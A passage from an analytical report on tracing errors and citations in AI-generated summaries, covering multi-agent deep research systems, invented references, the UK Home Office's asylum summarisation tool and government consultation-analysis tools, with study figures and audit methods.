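Suppose a researcher agent has read the five statements about the bridge and written this note: "Ambulance journeys take ten minutes longer (statement 2). One ambulance came late (statement 1). Lorries keep residents awake." The orchestrator could then make each of the four errors:

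| Sentence in the report | Error |
|---|---|
| "Ambulance journeys take twenty minutes longer (statement 2)." | Hallucination |
| "Lorries keep residents awake (statement 3)." | Uncited input reliance |
| "Ambulance journeys take ten minutes longer." | Uncited output |
| "Ambulance journeys take ten minutes longer, and one ambulance came late (statement 2)." | Insufficient citations |

The sentence about lorries is correct, and statement 3 supports it. It still counts as an error because the orchestrator took the point from a part of the note that had no citation. Step 5 is also strict, because if a note gives two sources for a fact and the report keeps only one, the judge discards that passage even if the remaining source is enough. An agent's error rate therefore measures how often it failed to pass on information with its sources, not the share of its sentences that are false.

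To trace an error in the final report, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence that its cited pages don't support and run the five steps on the orchestrator. If the sentence passes, they move to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeat the steps there. They stop when an agent fails or when they reach the original web pages.

One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force had set up an office for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon, and planned to put its tracking data into shared databases. The sentence cited three real articles, but they don't mention the plan to share data. The trace went as follows:

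| Agent | What its inputs contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Notes describing the plan, with the same citations | Passes |
| Researcher agent | A search summary describing the plan, with web addresses | Passes |
| Searcher | Web pages that don't mention the plan | Hallucination |

The searcher invented the plan, and the other two agents repeated it accurately. A person who opened the three articles would discover that the citation was wrong, but could not tell that the mistake came from a search summary.

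### Error rates in the three systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran each agent on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences per task, which gave between 110 and 200 sentences for most agents. The table shows the share of sampled sentences with an error.

| Work | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summary of one page | None written | 0.9% | 14.9% |
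| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | None written | None written |
| Notes by researcher agents | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters by the reporter | None written | 61.6% | None written |
| Final report by the orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few errors when they condensed a single page. AI-Q's summaries of several pages had a much higher error rate, 62.0%, which suggests that combining sources is the difficult part. But the number of pages wasn't the only difference, because Tavily wrote AI-Q's summaries and GPT-5 nano wrote MS-Agent's. The model clearly matters too, because TrajectoryKit's error rate was about 16 times MS-Agent's even though both summarise one page at a time.

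The kind of error also varied. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher agents but only 31% of those by its orchestrator. MS-Agent's orchestrator had none in the sample. In TrajectoryKit, where every agent runs the same model, hallucinations were the main error throughout. Hirsch and colleagues think the orchestrators' stronger models explain the difference, but they didn't test this by swapping the models.

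An agent's errors matter to readers only if they reach the final report, so the next table covers the final reports. Citation recall is again the share of claims with a correct citation.

| Measure | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors traced to other agents | 15.3% | 47.4% | 0% |
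| Hallucinations among all errors | 31% | 11% | 95% |

AI-Q's orchestrator accounts for 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, even though its own error rate is less than half that of the researcher agents. This is partly because the orchestrator uses only some of the notes, and partly because the trace runs backwards and stops at the first failing agent it reaches. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the trace attributes the whole error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and an earlier agent may also have made one.

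The same rule probably explains why the method attributed almost no errors to the searcher. Of AI-Q's errors, it attributed 200 to the orchestrator and 35 to the researcher agents, which leaves one for the searcher. The cislunar sentence therefore seems to be the only error in the sample that the method traced back to a search summary, even though 62.0% of the sampled sentences in those summaries had errors.

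### Agreement with people and the two fixes

To test the judge, Hirsch and colleagues asked graduate students to label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The judge's label matched the students' final label for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 63% to 86%.

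The guidelines for the students describe sentences from the final report, so the comparison with human labels apparently didn't cover the search summaries behind the 62.0% figure. The comparison also left out MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. A wrong verdict does more damage in a long trace, because the verdict at each step determines whether and where the search continues. An auditor checking a single sentence should treat the result as a lead and read the passages.

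Hirsch and colleagues then tried two separate changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher agents' notes with extracts from the pages they cited. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
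| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 points without a noticeable loss of quality. But the standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Comparing the versions task by task might give a clearer answer.

The added instruction did change which errors the orchestrator made. Sentences without a citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but all citation-related errors fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors made up a larger share than before. The researcher agents' share of errors in the final report rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, perhaps because the orchestrator's errors had previously hidden some of theirs.

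### Citations to pages that don't exist

People who test commercial systems usually see only the final report, but they can still distinguish three failures: the cited page doesn't exist, the page exists but doesn't support the claim, or the claim has no citation.

Models that write from memory are known to invent references. *MuninAI* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 146,000 invented references in the preprints and journal articles of 2025. Searching the web should prevent this, since the system can copy the address of a page it has opened, but some 2025 products still invented addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a cited address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no old copy.

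| 2025 product | Addresses cited | Did not work | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Most of OpenAI's dead links had once led to real pages. The true rates of invented links could be lower than those in the table, because the archive has gaps and a real page it never saved counts as invented once it goes offline. Rao and colleagues, however, describe their rates as lower bounds.

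Temporary server errors can distort such counts even more. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three open-weight models that searched biomedical databases. It at first treated these errors as missing records, which inflated the count of invented references more than tenfold. In the corrected count, about 35 of 4,863 references (0.7%) were invented.

Dead links are also fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for checking addresses, the share of broken links fell below 1% for all three. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in their own research agent. One of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links was dead, and at least 94% of links worked for each of the 11 commercial models.

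### Real pages that don't support the claim

A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. In one of Jeong's examples, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective. That is roughly correct, but the model's reference led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

Jeong had two models judge the real references from their titles and abstracts. GLM-5.1 rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 10.6% that way. People without medical training flagged fewer still. GLM-5.1 rated another 46.7% as only partly supporting the claim, so the failure rate depends heavily on how much support the judge requires.

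*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial products on investment reports about large US companies. It counted claims separately when the link was inaccessible, was too general, or led to a page whose content keeps changing.

| 2025 product | Source supports the claim | Claim absent from the source | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
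| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

Onweller and colleagues' results look worse, although their models are newer. The share of claims that sources supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests used different questions, agents and rules, so the difference doesn't show that citations have deteriorated. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. They could therefore count a sentence with no citation of its own as one whose citation failed, which mixes two of the three failures.

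Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times a model could use its tools, such as web search. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the abstract reports as 42%. The relative drops were 79% and 28%. They blame information overload. That would fit the high error rate of AI-Q's summaries of several pages, but longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

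A page may support a claim and still be the wrong one to rely on. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) checks for this separately, because cryptocurrency prices and other figures go out of date within hours and sources often conflict.

### Claims without a citation

Missing citations were common in ordinary search answers in 2025. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* analysed about 14,000 conversations and found no clickable source in 92% of Gemini's answers. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question but cited only three or four. The uncited pages may also have influenced the answer.

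Newer models can cite sources for almost all their claims when the task demands it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. On its strictest count, Claude Opus 5 cited sources for 97.9% of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them, while the older GPT-4.1 mini did so for 47.7%. These were answers to clinical questions, so the rates may be lower in a long report that several agents have condensed. *BizSage* (2026) compared several specialised research agents and found that some still leave out citations altogether.

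### Tests of the latest systems

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent systems on 40 tasks. On evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.09 out of 100, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 69.58, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.11. These scores combine ratings of the sources and how well they support the claims with comparisons between reports, so 86.09 doesn't mean that 86% of the citations were correct. The automatic judge agreed with people on which of two reports had better evidence, or whether they tied, in only 58.75% of 80 comparisons.

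*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gives more direct evidence that recent models still overstate what real sources show. It asked models whether earlier papers had studied a research question. Three models, including OpenAI's Astra, cited loosely related papers and described 18 to 24% of them as near matches. In a follow-up test with supplied papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. The systems' own checks rejected 21 of those 26, but also 3 of the 12 correct claims.

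A separate checking step can therefore help even if the same model carries it out. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports that its citation checker caught every citation its developers had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper, with no false alarms on the others. But planted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes by itself.

### What the intermediate notes add

An auditor who has the notes and logs can often recover sources missing from the report. The sentence about Berkshire Hathaway had no citation, but the note behind it gave the address of the shareholder letter. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite an internal code such as "Note: 02e74b", which means nothing to a reader. Hirsch and colleagues ignored these codes when they scored the reports, so some of MS-Agent's low citation recall reflects lost links to sources that exist. An auditor could restore these links using the web addresses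 in the notes.

The logs also record which pages the system retrieved. Hirsch and colleagues used them to remove citations to pages that no agent had opened, so they didn't have to infer from a web archive whether an address was invented. They also checked claims against the text the system had received, which matters when a page has since changed or moved behind a paywall.

Errors can be traced this way only if someone has saved a record of the run. Hirsch and colleagues had to add code to AI-Q to record its steps in a usable form. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research agents, found that developers had released the code for 83% of 24 working systems, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

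Even complete notes don't contain evidence that no agent looked for. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) points out that a report can fail even when every claim in it has support, because the system divided up the question badly or chose the wrong search terms. Hirsch and colleagues start from sentences in the report, so their method would also miss a relevant source that a researcher agent read and left out.

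### Why support in the notes doesn't show influence

If a sentence passes Hirsch and colleagues' test, the agent's inputs support it, but the agent may still have written it from its weights, as with a post-rationalised citation. If several notes contain the same fact, the trace may also follow a note that the orchestrator didn't use.

One of the hallucinations in AI-Q shows how this can happen. The orchestrator wrote a sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for safer food, and its notes didn't support parts of it. The cited study discussed some of those unsupported points, which suggests that they came from the model's training. If a researcher agent had included the same points in a note, the sentence would have looked supported, and nobody could have told from the text whether the orchestrator had used the note.

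Jeong's experiment suggests that searching sometimes contributes little to an answer. GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 59.6% of 423 difficult biomedical questions with its search tools and 55.6% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets of answers may have differed in their details, so this doesn't show that the model didn't use its search results.

Saved notes make it easier to test whether a fact influenced the conclusion, because an auditor can edit the fact in the notes, as with the ambulances and fire engines, and rerun the orchestrator without repeating the search. The auditor has to edit every note that contains the fact, and the plan if the fact appears there too.

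## Asylum interview summaries at the UK Home Office

The Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool condenses an interview transcript for the Home Office official who decides the asylum claim. Its summaries should be easier to trace than those of a research agent that condenses many web pages, because each has a single known source. But the pilot version gave no references to the transcript, and the applicant, who is most likely to notice a missing fact, never sees the summary.

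### How the tool works

Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A language model writes a short summary of the transcript, which caseworkers use to get to know a case or refresh their memory. They must still read the evidence.

The Home Office has not named the model. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Home Office uses through Microsoft's cloud service. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to freedom of information requests. The Home Office refused to release the prompts, so outsiders don't know which facts it tells the model to include.

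The pilot's designers left out references to keep the system technically simpler. The Home Office wrote that it could revisit the decision later, but it has not yet published an evaluation of the live version.

The Open Rights Group says ACS was rolled out to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. Ministers' answers to MPs, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, mostly fit that date. On 20 April a minister wrote that the full rollout was due that month (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Eight days later another minister wrote that ACS was "not yet fully operational". The rollout therefore probably started at the end of April or went ahead in stages.

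### The pilot

The pilot ran for two eight-week periods in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it; in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Caseworkers reported their own times, and the ministry chose the two participating offices for their availability. Some users said they saved little time because the summary had no references.

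In the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% for inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The time saving and the finding that decisions were of similar quality in both groups therefore apply only to summaries that specialists had already approved. In live use, specialists check only a sample, so caseworkers can receive the kind of summary that specialists removed in the pilot.

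Only 26 people replied to the user survey after the first period. Of these, 77% found that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 42% thought it held the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that caseworkers saved the 23 minutes on reading the transcript, so the summary must have replaced some of that reading. That may be right, but a summary can also speed up reading because readers then know what to expect, and users did describe it as a refresher. Figures for how much of the transcript each group read would help settle the question, but the evaluation gives none.

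The Open Rights Group also doubts that the tool has sped up the asylum system. The Electronic Immigration Network's article *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's calculation that monthly initial decisions have fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025. Staffing or the mix of cases could explain the fall, so it is weak evidence about the tool.

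### What counted as a failure

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth, working from the ministry's replies to freedom of information requests, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. EIN, citing the Open Rights Group's full report, gives the same sample size and failure rate. The other 19 summaries neither passed nor failed at this stage. Specialists then reviewed again 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of those (15% of the original sample) failed.

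The Home Office's reply, which Illingworth quotes, gives two grounds for failure. A summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid", or if they score it 2 or lower for consistency, meaning factual accuracy. The marking form's three other criteria include relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score doesn't make a summary fail.

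Illingworth concludes that a summary cannot fail because of what it omits. This goes slightly too far, because specialists could call a summary useless if it left out the whole basis of the asylum claim. But a clear, accurate summary that omitted one decisive fact could pass.

It is also hard to compare these rates with the pilot's 9%, as the Open Rights Group does, because the pilot removed summaries for missing information, whereas the live check can fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful. Even if the specialists chose the summaries at random, sampling error means the true rate behind the 22% could be anywhere from roughly 17 to 28%. A substantial minority of summaries fail the ministry's own standard, but it is unclear from the figures how many have serious omissions.

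The Open Rights Group calculates that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the group assumed about 70,000, based on the number of cases the ministry handles each month. If the rollout was gradual, the true share is higher. Either way, a random sample of 203 would be large enough to estimate the failure rate. The bigger problem is that nearly all the other summaries reached caseworkers without a specialist's check.

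The Home Office treats caseworkers as the check on these summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson also said that the ministry monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP asked in April how the ministry prevented inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, and the minister replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence in a case. This safeguard depends on how well caseworkers can compare a summary with a long transcript, and references would make that easier.

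### Three ways to add references

Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, distinguish three ways to connect a generated text to its sources:

- **Citing while writing.** The model adds references as it writes the summary.
- **Selecting first.** The model picks passages from the transcript and then writes only from those.
- **Matching afterwards.** A separate step takes each finished sentence and looks for the passages that relate to it.

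Citing while writing is the simplest method to add, but the planted-phrase experiments showed that a model can cite a passage because of a few matching words. Selecting first leaves a useful record of the model's choices, but the Home Office would have to redesign the tool. Matching afterwards works on existing summaries and needs no access to the model that wrote them. It can show that a passage supports the summary, but not that the passage influenced it. However, a caseworker mainly needs to know whether the claimant said what the summary reports.

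### Finding the source of a wrong sentence

Matching tools usually return nothing when no passage supports a sentence. The reader then can't tell whether the model invented the sentence, distorted something real, or wrote a correct sentence that the tool failed to match. Ernst and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of source sentences that a reader needs to judge the summary sentence, even if it is wrong. Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Police held the claimant for three days in March." The tool could return any of the following:

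| Relation to the summary | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| Evidence | "The police kept me for three days in March." |
| Contradiction | "The police never held me." |
| Near match | "The army held me for three days in March." |
| Expected place | An answer about the events of March that mentions no detention |
| None | Nothing relevant |

Two experts classified the incorrect sentences in 45 summaries of meetings and broadcast conversations. They labelled 11% as contradictions and 36% as near matches, so for nearly half, a specific source passage showed the error. For another 36%, the experts could only point to where the information should have been, and for 17% they found nothing relevant.

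*Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of summaries for analysts, also classifies mismatches between a summary and its linked passages, including wrong actions, wrong people or things, and wrong circumstances. These categories would suit an asylum file, where replacing "army" with "police" could change the assessment of a claim.

Ernst and colleagues then tested whether highlighting the matched passages helped people check summaries. The accuracy figures give equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect sentences, so guessing would score 50%.

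| Who chose the highlights | Time per sentence, without and with highlights | Accuracy, without and with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 108 and 76 seconds | 78% and 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 118 and 86 seconds | 77% and 68% |

The 30% time saving in the paper's abstract comes from the first row. Four research students checked 76 sentences using highlights that other people had prepared, and the saving excludes the preparation time. A working system would need a model to choose the passages. With Gemini's highlights, checking was still faster but less accurate. That test had only two participants and 14 documents, so the drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but the participants complained that the highlights often covered several paragraphs.

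An automatic checker might not do better. GPT-4o judged sentences correctly 75.7% of the time when it had the full document, but only 67.6% when it had just the passages people had selected. Several weaker models improved with the shorter text.

The documents averaged 950 words, far less than a long asylum interview. Highlights could save more time on a longer transcript, but the right passage would also be harder to find. Ernst and colleagues found that summary sentences drawing on the last tenth of a document were nearly twice as likely to be wrong as right. Older models wrote those summaries, so GPT-4o may not have this weakness, but an auditor should still check how the tool handles the final pages of an interview.

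### Tracing a phrase the reader selects

A caseworker may doubt only one detail in a long sentence. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader select a phrase, then traces it to its source in two steps. The first step rewrites the phrase as a statement that makes sense alone. If the reader selects "they deserve to know what they are eating" from an answer about food labels, the rewrite names consumers instead of "they". The second step finds the source passages that support this statement, either by asking a language model or by comparing the internal activations for words in the source and the output.

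Asking a model worked much better. In a test on summaries of several news articles, it cut the text a reader had to check from about 1,680 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". But the shorter passages often left out essential information. When the researchers checked a small sample by hand, the full articles supported 91.5% of the stand-alone statements, but the selected passages supported only 39.0%. For long answers to questions, support fell from 90.9% to 59.5%.

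Hirsch and colleagues found that the tool often missed the passage that established the wider subject. In one case it found the "issues" at a confirmation hearing but not the text showing that the hearing was for the US Supreme Court. In an asylum interview, the tool might find "Then he threatened me" but miss the earlier answer that identified "he" as a police officer. The caseworker would see the threat but would have to search the transcript to find out who made it.

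### Facts that never reach the summary

All these methods start from the summary, so if the model leaves out a fact, the reader has no referenced sentence to check or phrase to select. A summary can therefore be misleading even if every sentence in it has a correct reference.

Take an invented claimant who organised strikes and fled after an arrest. The tool writes: "The claimant organised strikes at a port (answer 12). Police held her for three days in March (answer 19). She returned to the capital in June (answer 44)." An auditor reads the transcript, lists the statements that could affect the decision, and looks for each one in the summary:

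| Answer | Statement in the transcript | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | "I organised two strikes at the port." | Yes |
| 19 | "The police held me for three days in March." | Yes |
| 20 | "They beat me and told me to leave the union." | No |
| 44 | "In June I went back to the capital." | Yes |
| 44 | "My mother was dying, and I hid at my aunt's house." | No |
| 58 | "I said March before, but it was May." | No |

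All three summary sentences have a supporting reference, so a check from the summary back to the transcript gives 3 out of 3. Checking from the transcript to the summary, the auditor finds only 3 of the 6 statements, and answer 58 shows that one of those has the wrong month. The summary omits the beating, which makes the arrest look less serious, and the reason for her return, so a caseworker might conclude that she wasn't afraid to go back.

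The reference to answer 44 might help if it opened the whole answer, because the caseworker would then see why the applicant returned. Highlighting only the words that support the summary would save reading time, but it would draw attention away from the explanation beside them, which the summary left out.

Every summary omits something, so the auditor has to decide which statements from the interview could affect the asylum decision. The auditor should list them before reading the summary, since seeing AI output first can influence a reviewer's judgement. A second model could draft the list, but it might overlook the same facts as the model that wrote the summary. The Home Office could test for such omissions by adding known facts to practice transcripts and counting how often they appear in the summaries.

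Making the list requires reading the full transcript, and doing that for every case would use up the time the tool saves. A random sample is more practical, though it has to be fairly large. If an auditor checked 60 summaries and found no serious omissions, the true rate of serious omissions could still be as high as about 5%.

### Who can check the summary?

Caseworkers have both the transcript and the summary, but the tool is meant to reduce the time they spend on the transcript. They can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the specialists' failure rate of 22% held more widely, even 1,000 summaries would contain about 220 failures. Caseworkers evidently report few of them, either because they don't notice the problems or because they turn to the transcript instead. The ministry's monthly quality check covers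 whether caseworkers considered all the evidence, but not whether the summary was accurate.

The claimant knows best what the summary should contain. Illingworth points out that claimants may correct the interview transcript but cannot see the summary. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them it uses AI. A claimant might notice that a refusal ignored an important fact, but couldn't tell whether the tool had left it out of the summary or the caseworker had read it and given it no weight. According to a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries may breach data protection law.

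In June 2026, the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilots, on grounds of policy-making and confidentiality (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The Home Office plans no independent audit while the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". According to Bot Mutiny, the Open Rights Group told WIRED that the borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office's immigration work, had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The inspector has not confirmed an inspection.

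The Home Office could show claimants the summary when they check the transcript. Many would need a translation or a lawyer's help, but they could point out that the summary omits a beating or gives the wrong month without knowing anything about the model. If a claimant then corrected the transcript, someone would have to run the tool again. The file should record which version of the transcript each summary was based on. Otherwise, an auditor could conclude that the model had left out a correction that was never in its input.

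## Public consultations in the UK: from responses to themes

A public consultation can bring in answers from thousands of people, so officials usually sort the answers into themes and count how often each theme appears. Two British government tools now use language models for this work. The Incubator for AI, a government team, developed Consult for use across departments, and the Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. Both tools link each theme to the responses assigned to it, so an auditor can read what people wrote. The pilot version of the Home Office tool, which condenses what one asylum applicant said, had no such links. But a link doesn't show whether the list of themes was complete, or whether a real person wrote the response.

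### How the tools sort responses

The government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Traditionally, a team reads some of the responses, agrees on a list of themes, and then marks which themes appear in each response. Consult and CAT divide this work between models and officials:

1. A model reads the responses to a question in batches and proposes themes for each batch.
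2. A model merges similar themes into one shorter list.
3. Officials edit the list. They can add, remove, reword, combine or split themes.
4. A model goes through the responses one by one and assigns each to any of the final themes that fit.
5. Officials see how often each theme appears, read responses and write the report. Consult shows the counts and the responses in a dashboard.

*Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, gives more detail. The Consult tool, which then ran on GPT-4o, first labels each response as for or against the proposal. After merging the themes, it rewords them to remove any sign of agreement or disagreement. In the bridge consultation, a theme called "Cycling" could therefore include both the parent whose children now cycle to school and a driver who thinks cyclists already have enough routes.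 An auditor would need the for-or-against labels as well as the count to know whether the responses in that theme support or oppose the closure.

CAT, the Department for Transport's consultation analysis tool, uses Google's Gemini models. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains that several model runs propose themes from the same responses, with the responses in a different order each time. In the mapping step, CAT assigns a theme to a response only if most of the models agree. CAT also lists "golden insights", which are themes that only a few people raised but that could matter for policy.

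### Following a theme back to a response

Merging can hide differences that matter. Suppose a model sorts three of the bridge statements like this:

| Statement | First theme | Theme after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ambulance came late | Late ambulances | Emergency vehicles |
| 2. Journeys take ten minutes longer | Paramedics' journey times | Emergency vehicles |
| 3. Lorries and sirens at night | Noise from sirens | Emergency vehicles |

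The council could then report that three of five residents raised concerns about emergency vehicles. Many readers would assume all three had complained about delays. An auditor who opened the theme would see that one of the three responses was about noise, but in a theme with 3,000 responses, nobody would notice such a mismatch without reading many of them.

CAT makes such mergers easier to check because users can trace a merged theme back to the original ones and read the model's comment on why it combined them. Consult also gives a reason for each theme it assigns to a response. These explanations can help a reviewer spot a mistake, but they are only weak evidence of how the model made its choice.

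The links also don't show which responses led the model to propose a theme. Consult first generates a list of themes for a whole batch of responses. A model then compares each response with the finished list and links it to the themes it judges the response to support. To find out which responses influenced the list, an auditor would have to remove some of them and generate the themes again. That wouldn't explain a theme that an official added by hand, though CAT's reviewers have to write a comment justifying each theme they keep or add.

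Once responses have been grouped into themes, tracing a conclusion back to them depends on what officials write down. The Department for Transport's guidance encourages phrases like "a dominant view was" instead of exact percentages. This is sensible, because people choose whether to respond and the counts contain errors, but readers can't recover a number from the phrase.

A theme's count also does not show how much weight ministers gave it. In the 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping, 307 respondents disclosed links to the tobacco industry. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) states that officials analysed these responses alongside the others but, because of a World Health Organization treaty, did not consider them when deciding policy. An auditor who found a tobacco company's response under a theme could wrongly conclude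 that it had influenced the decision.

### Testing Consult on Pathways to Work

The largest published test of Consult used Pathways to Work, a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about reforming health and disability benefits. In the test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. They saw one answer at a time, with Consult's themes already ticked, and changed the ticks if they disagreed.

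Two reviewers independently checked each answer in the first phase, and one reviewer did so in the second. After the consultation closed, the Incubator for AI ran a smaller check to see whether the themes still fitted the later responses.

| Phase | Answers | Comparison | Identical themes | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double review | 17,000 | One reviewer with another | 65% | 0.710 |
| Single review | 70,738 | Consult with a reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
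| Check after closing | 3,400 | Consult with a reviewer | 73% | 0.849 |

The F1 score is an average over answers. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, that answer scores 0.80. The Incubator for AI concludes from Consult's higher score that the tool's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

During the single review, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, or about 27 additions and 9 removals for every 100 answers. The Incubator for AI takes this to mean that reviewers were more inclined than Consult to include a theme. If the reviewers were right, Consult also missed themes about three times as often as it assigned wrong ones. If a missed theme isn't added, the count for that theme leaves out someone who made the point.

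The median review took 19 seconds. Answers reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which most people can read in about 8 seconds. That leaves enough time to look over the ticked themes, but not to think carefully about every theme on the list. Reviewers spent longer on long answers and on those they changed more, so they weren't simply clicking through.

### Why the comparison may flatter Consult

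People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, an effect known as anchoring bias. A reviewer who is unsure about a theme can save Consult's answer unchanged, and the test counts this as agreement.

The comparison favours Consult, even though both reviewers in the double review also started from Consult's themes, which should have raised their agreement with each other. Suppose each reviewer leaves 80% of the answers unchanged, they choose independently which ones to edit, and they never make the same edit. Consult then matches each reviewer on 80% of the answers, but the reviewers match each other on only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). This would happen even if Consult's themes were poor and the reviewers missed most of the mistakes.

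Another problem is that the two scores come from different phases. Policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the phases, so part of the improvement may come from a clearer list. The results for a separate set of responses, which people had submitted through a campaign website, show how much the phase can matter:

| Campaign responses | Consult with a reviewer | One reviewer with another |
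|---|---|---|
| Double review | About 0.46 and 0.42 | About 0.48 |
| Single review | About 0.86 | Not measured |

In the double review, Consult did slightly worse than the reviewers, although the difference could be due to chance. Comparing its 0.86 from the single review with the reviewers' 0.48 from the double review would make it look far better than people. The headline comparison of 0.816 with 0.710 mixes the phases in the same way. The Incubator for AI describes the campaign results as encouraging, but Consult's score nearly doubles between phases, and that needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. The themes, the reviewers or their way of working may have changed.

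People did better than Consult in an earlier and much smaller test. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser provided the reference answers. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for the two advisers. The measure gave no credit for partial matches, so it understates both Consult's and the advisers' performance. But the advisers made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, in almost 2.5% of cases, while Consult made none.

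### Blind and non-blind tests of CAT

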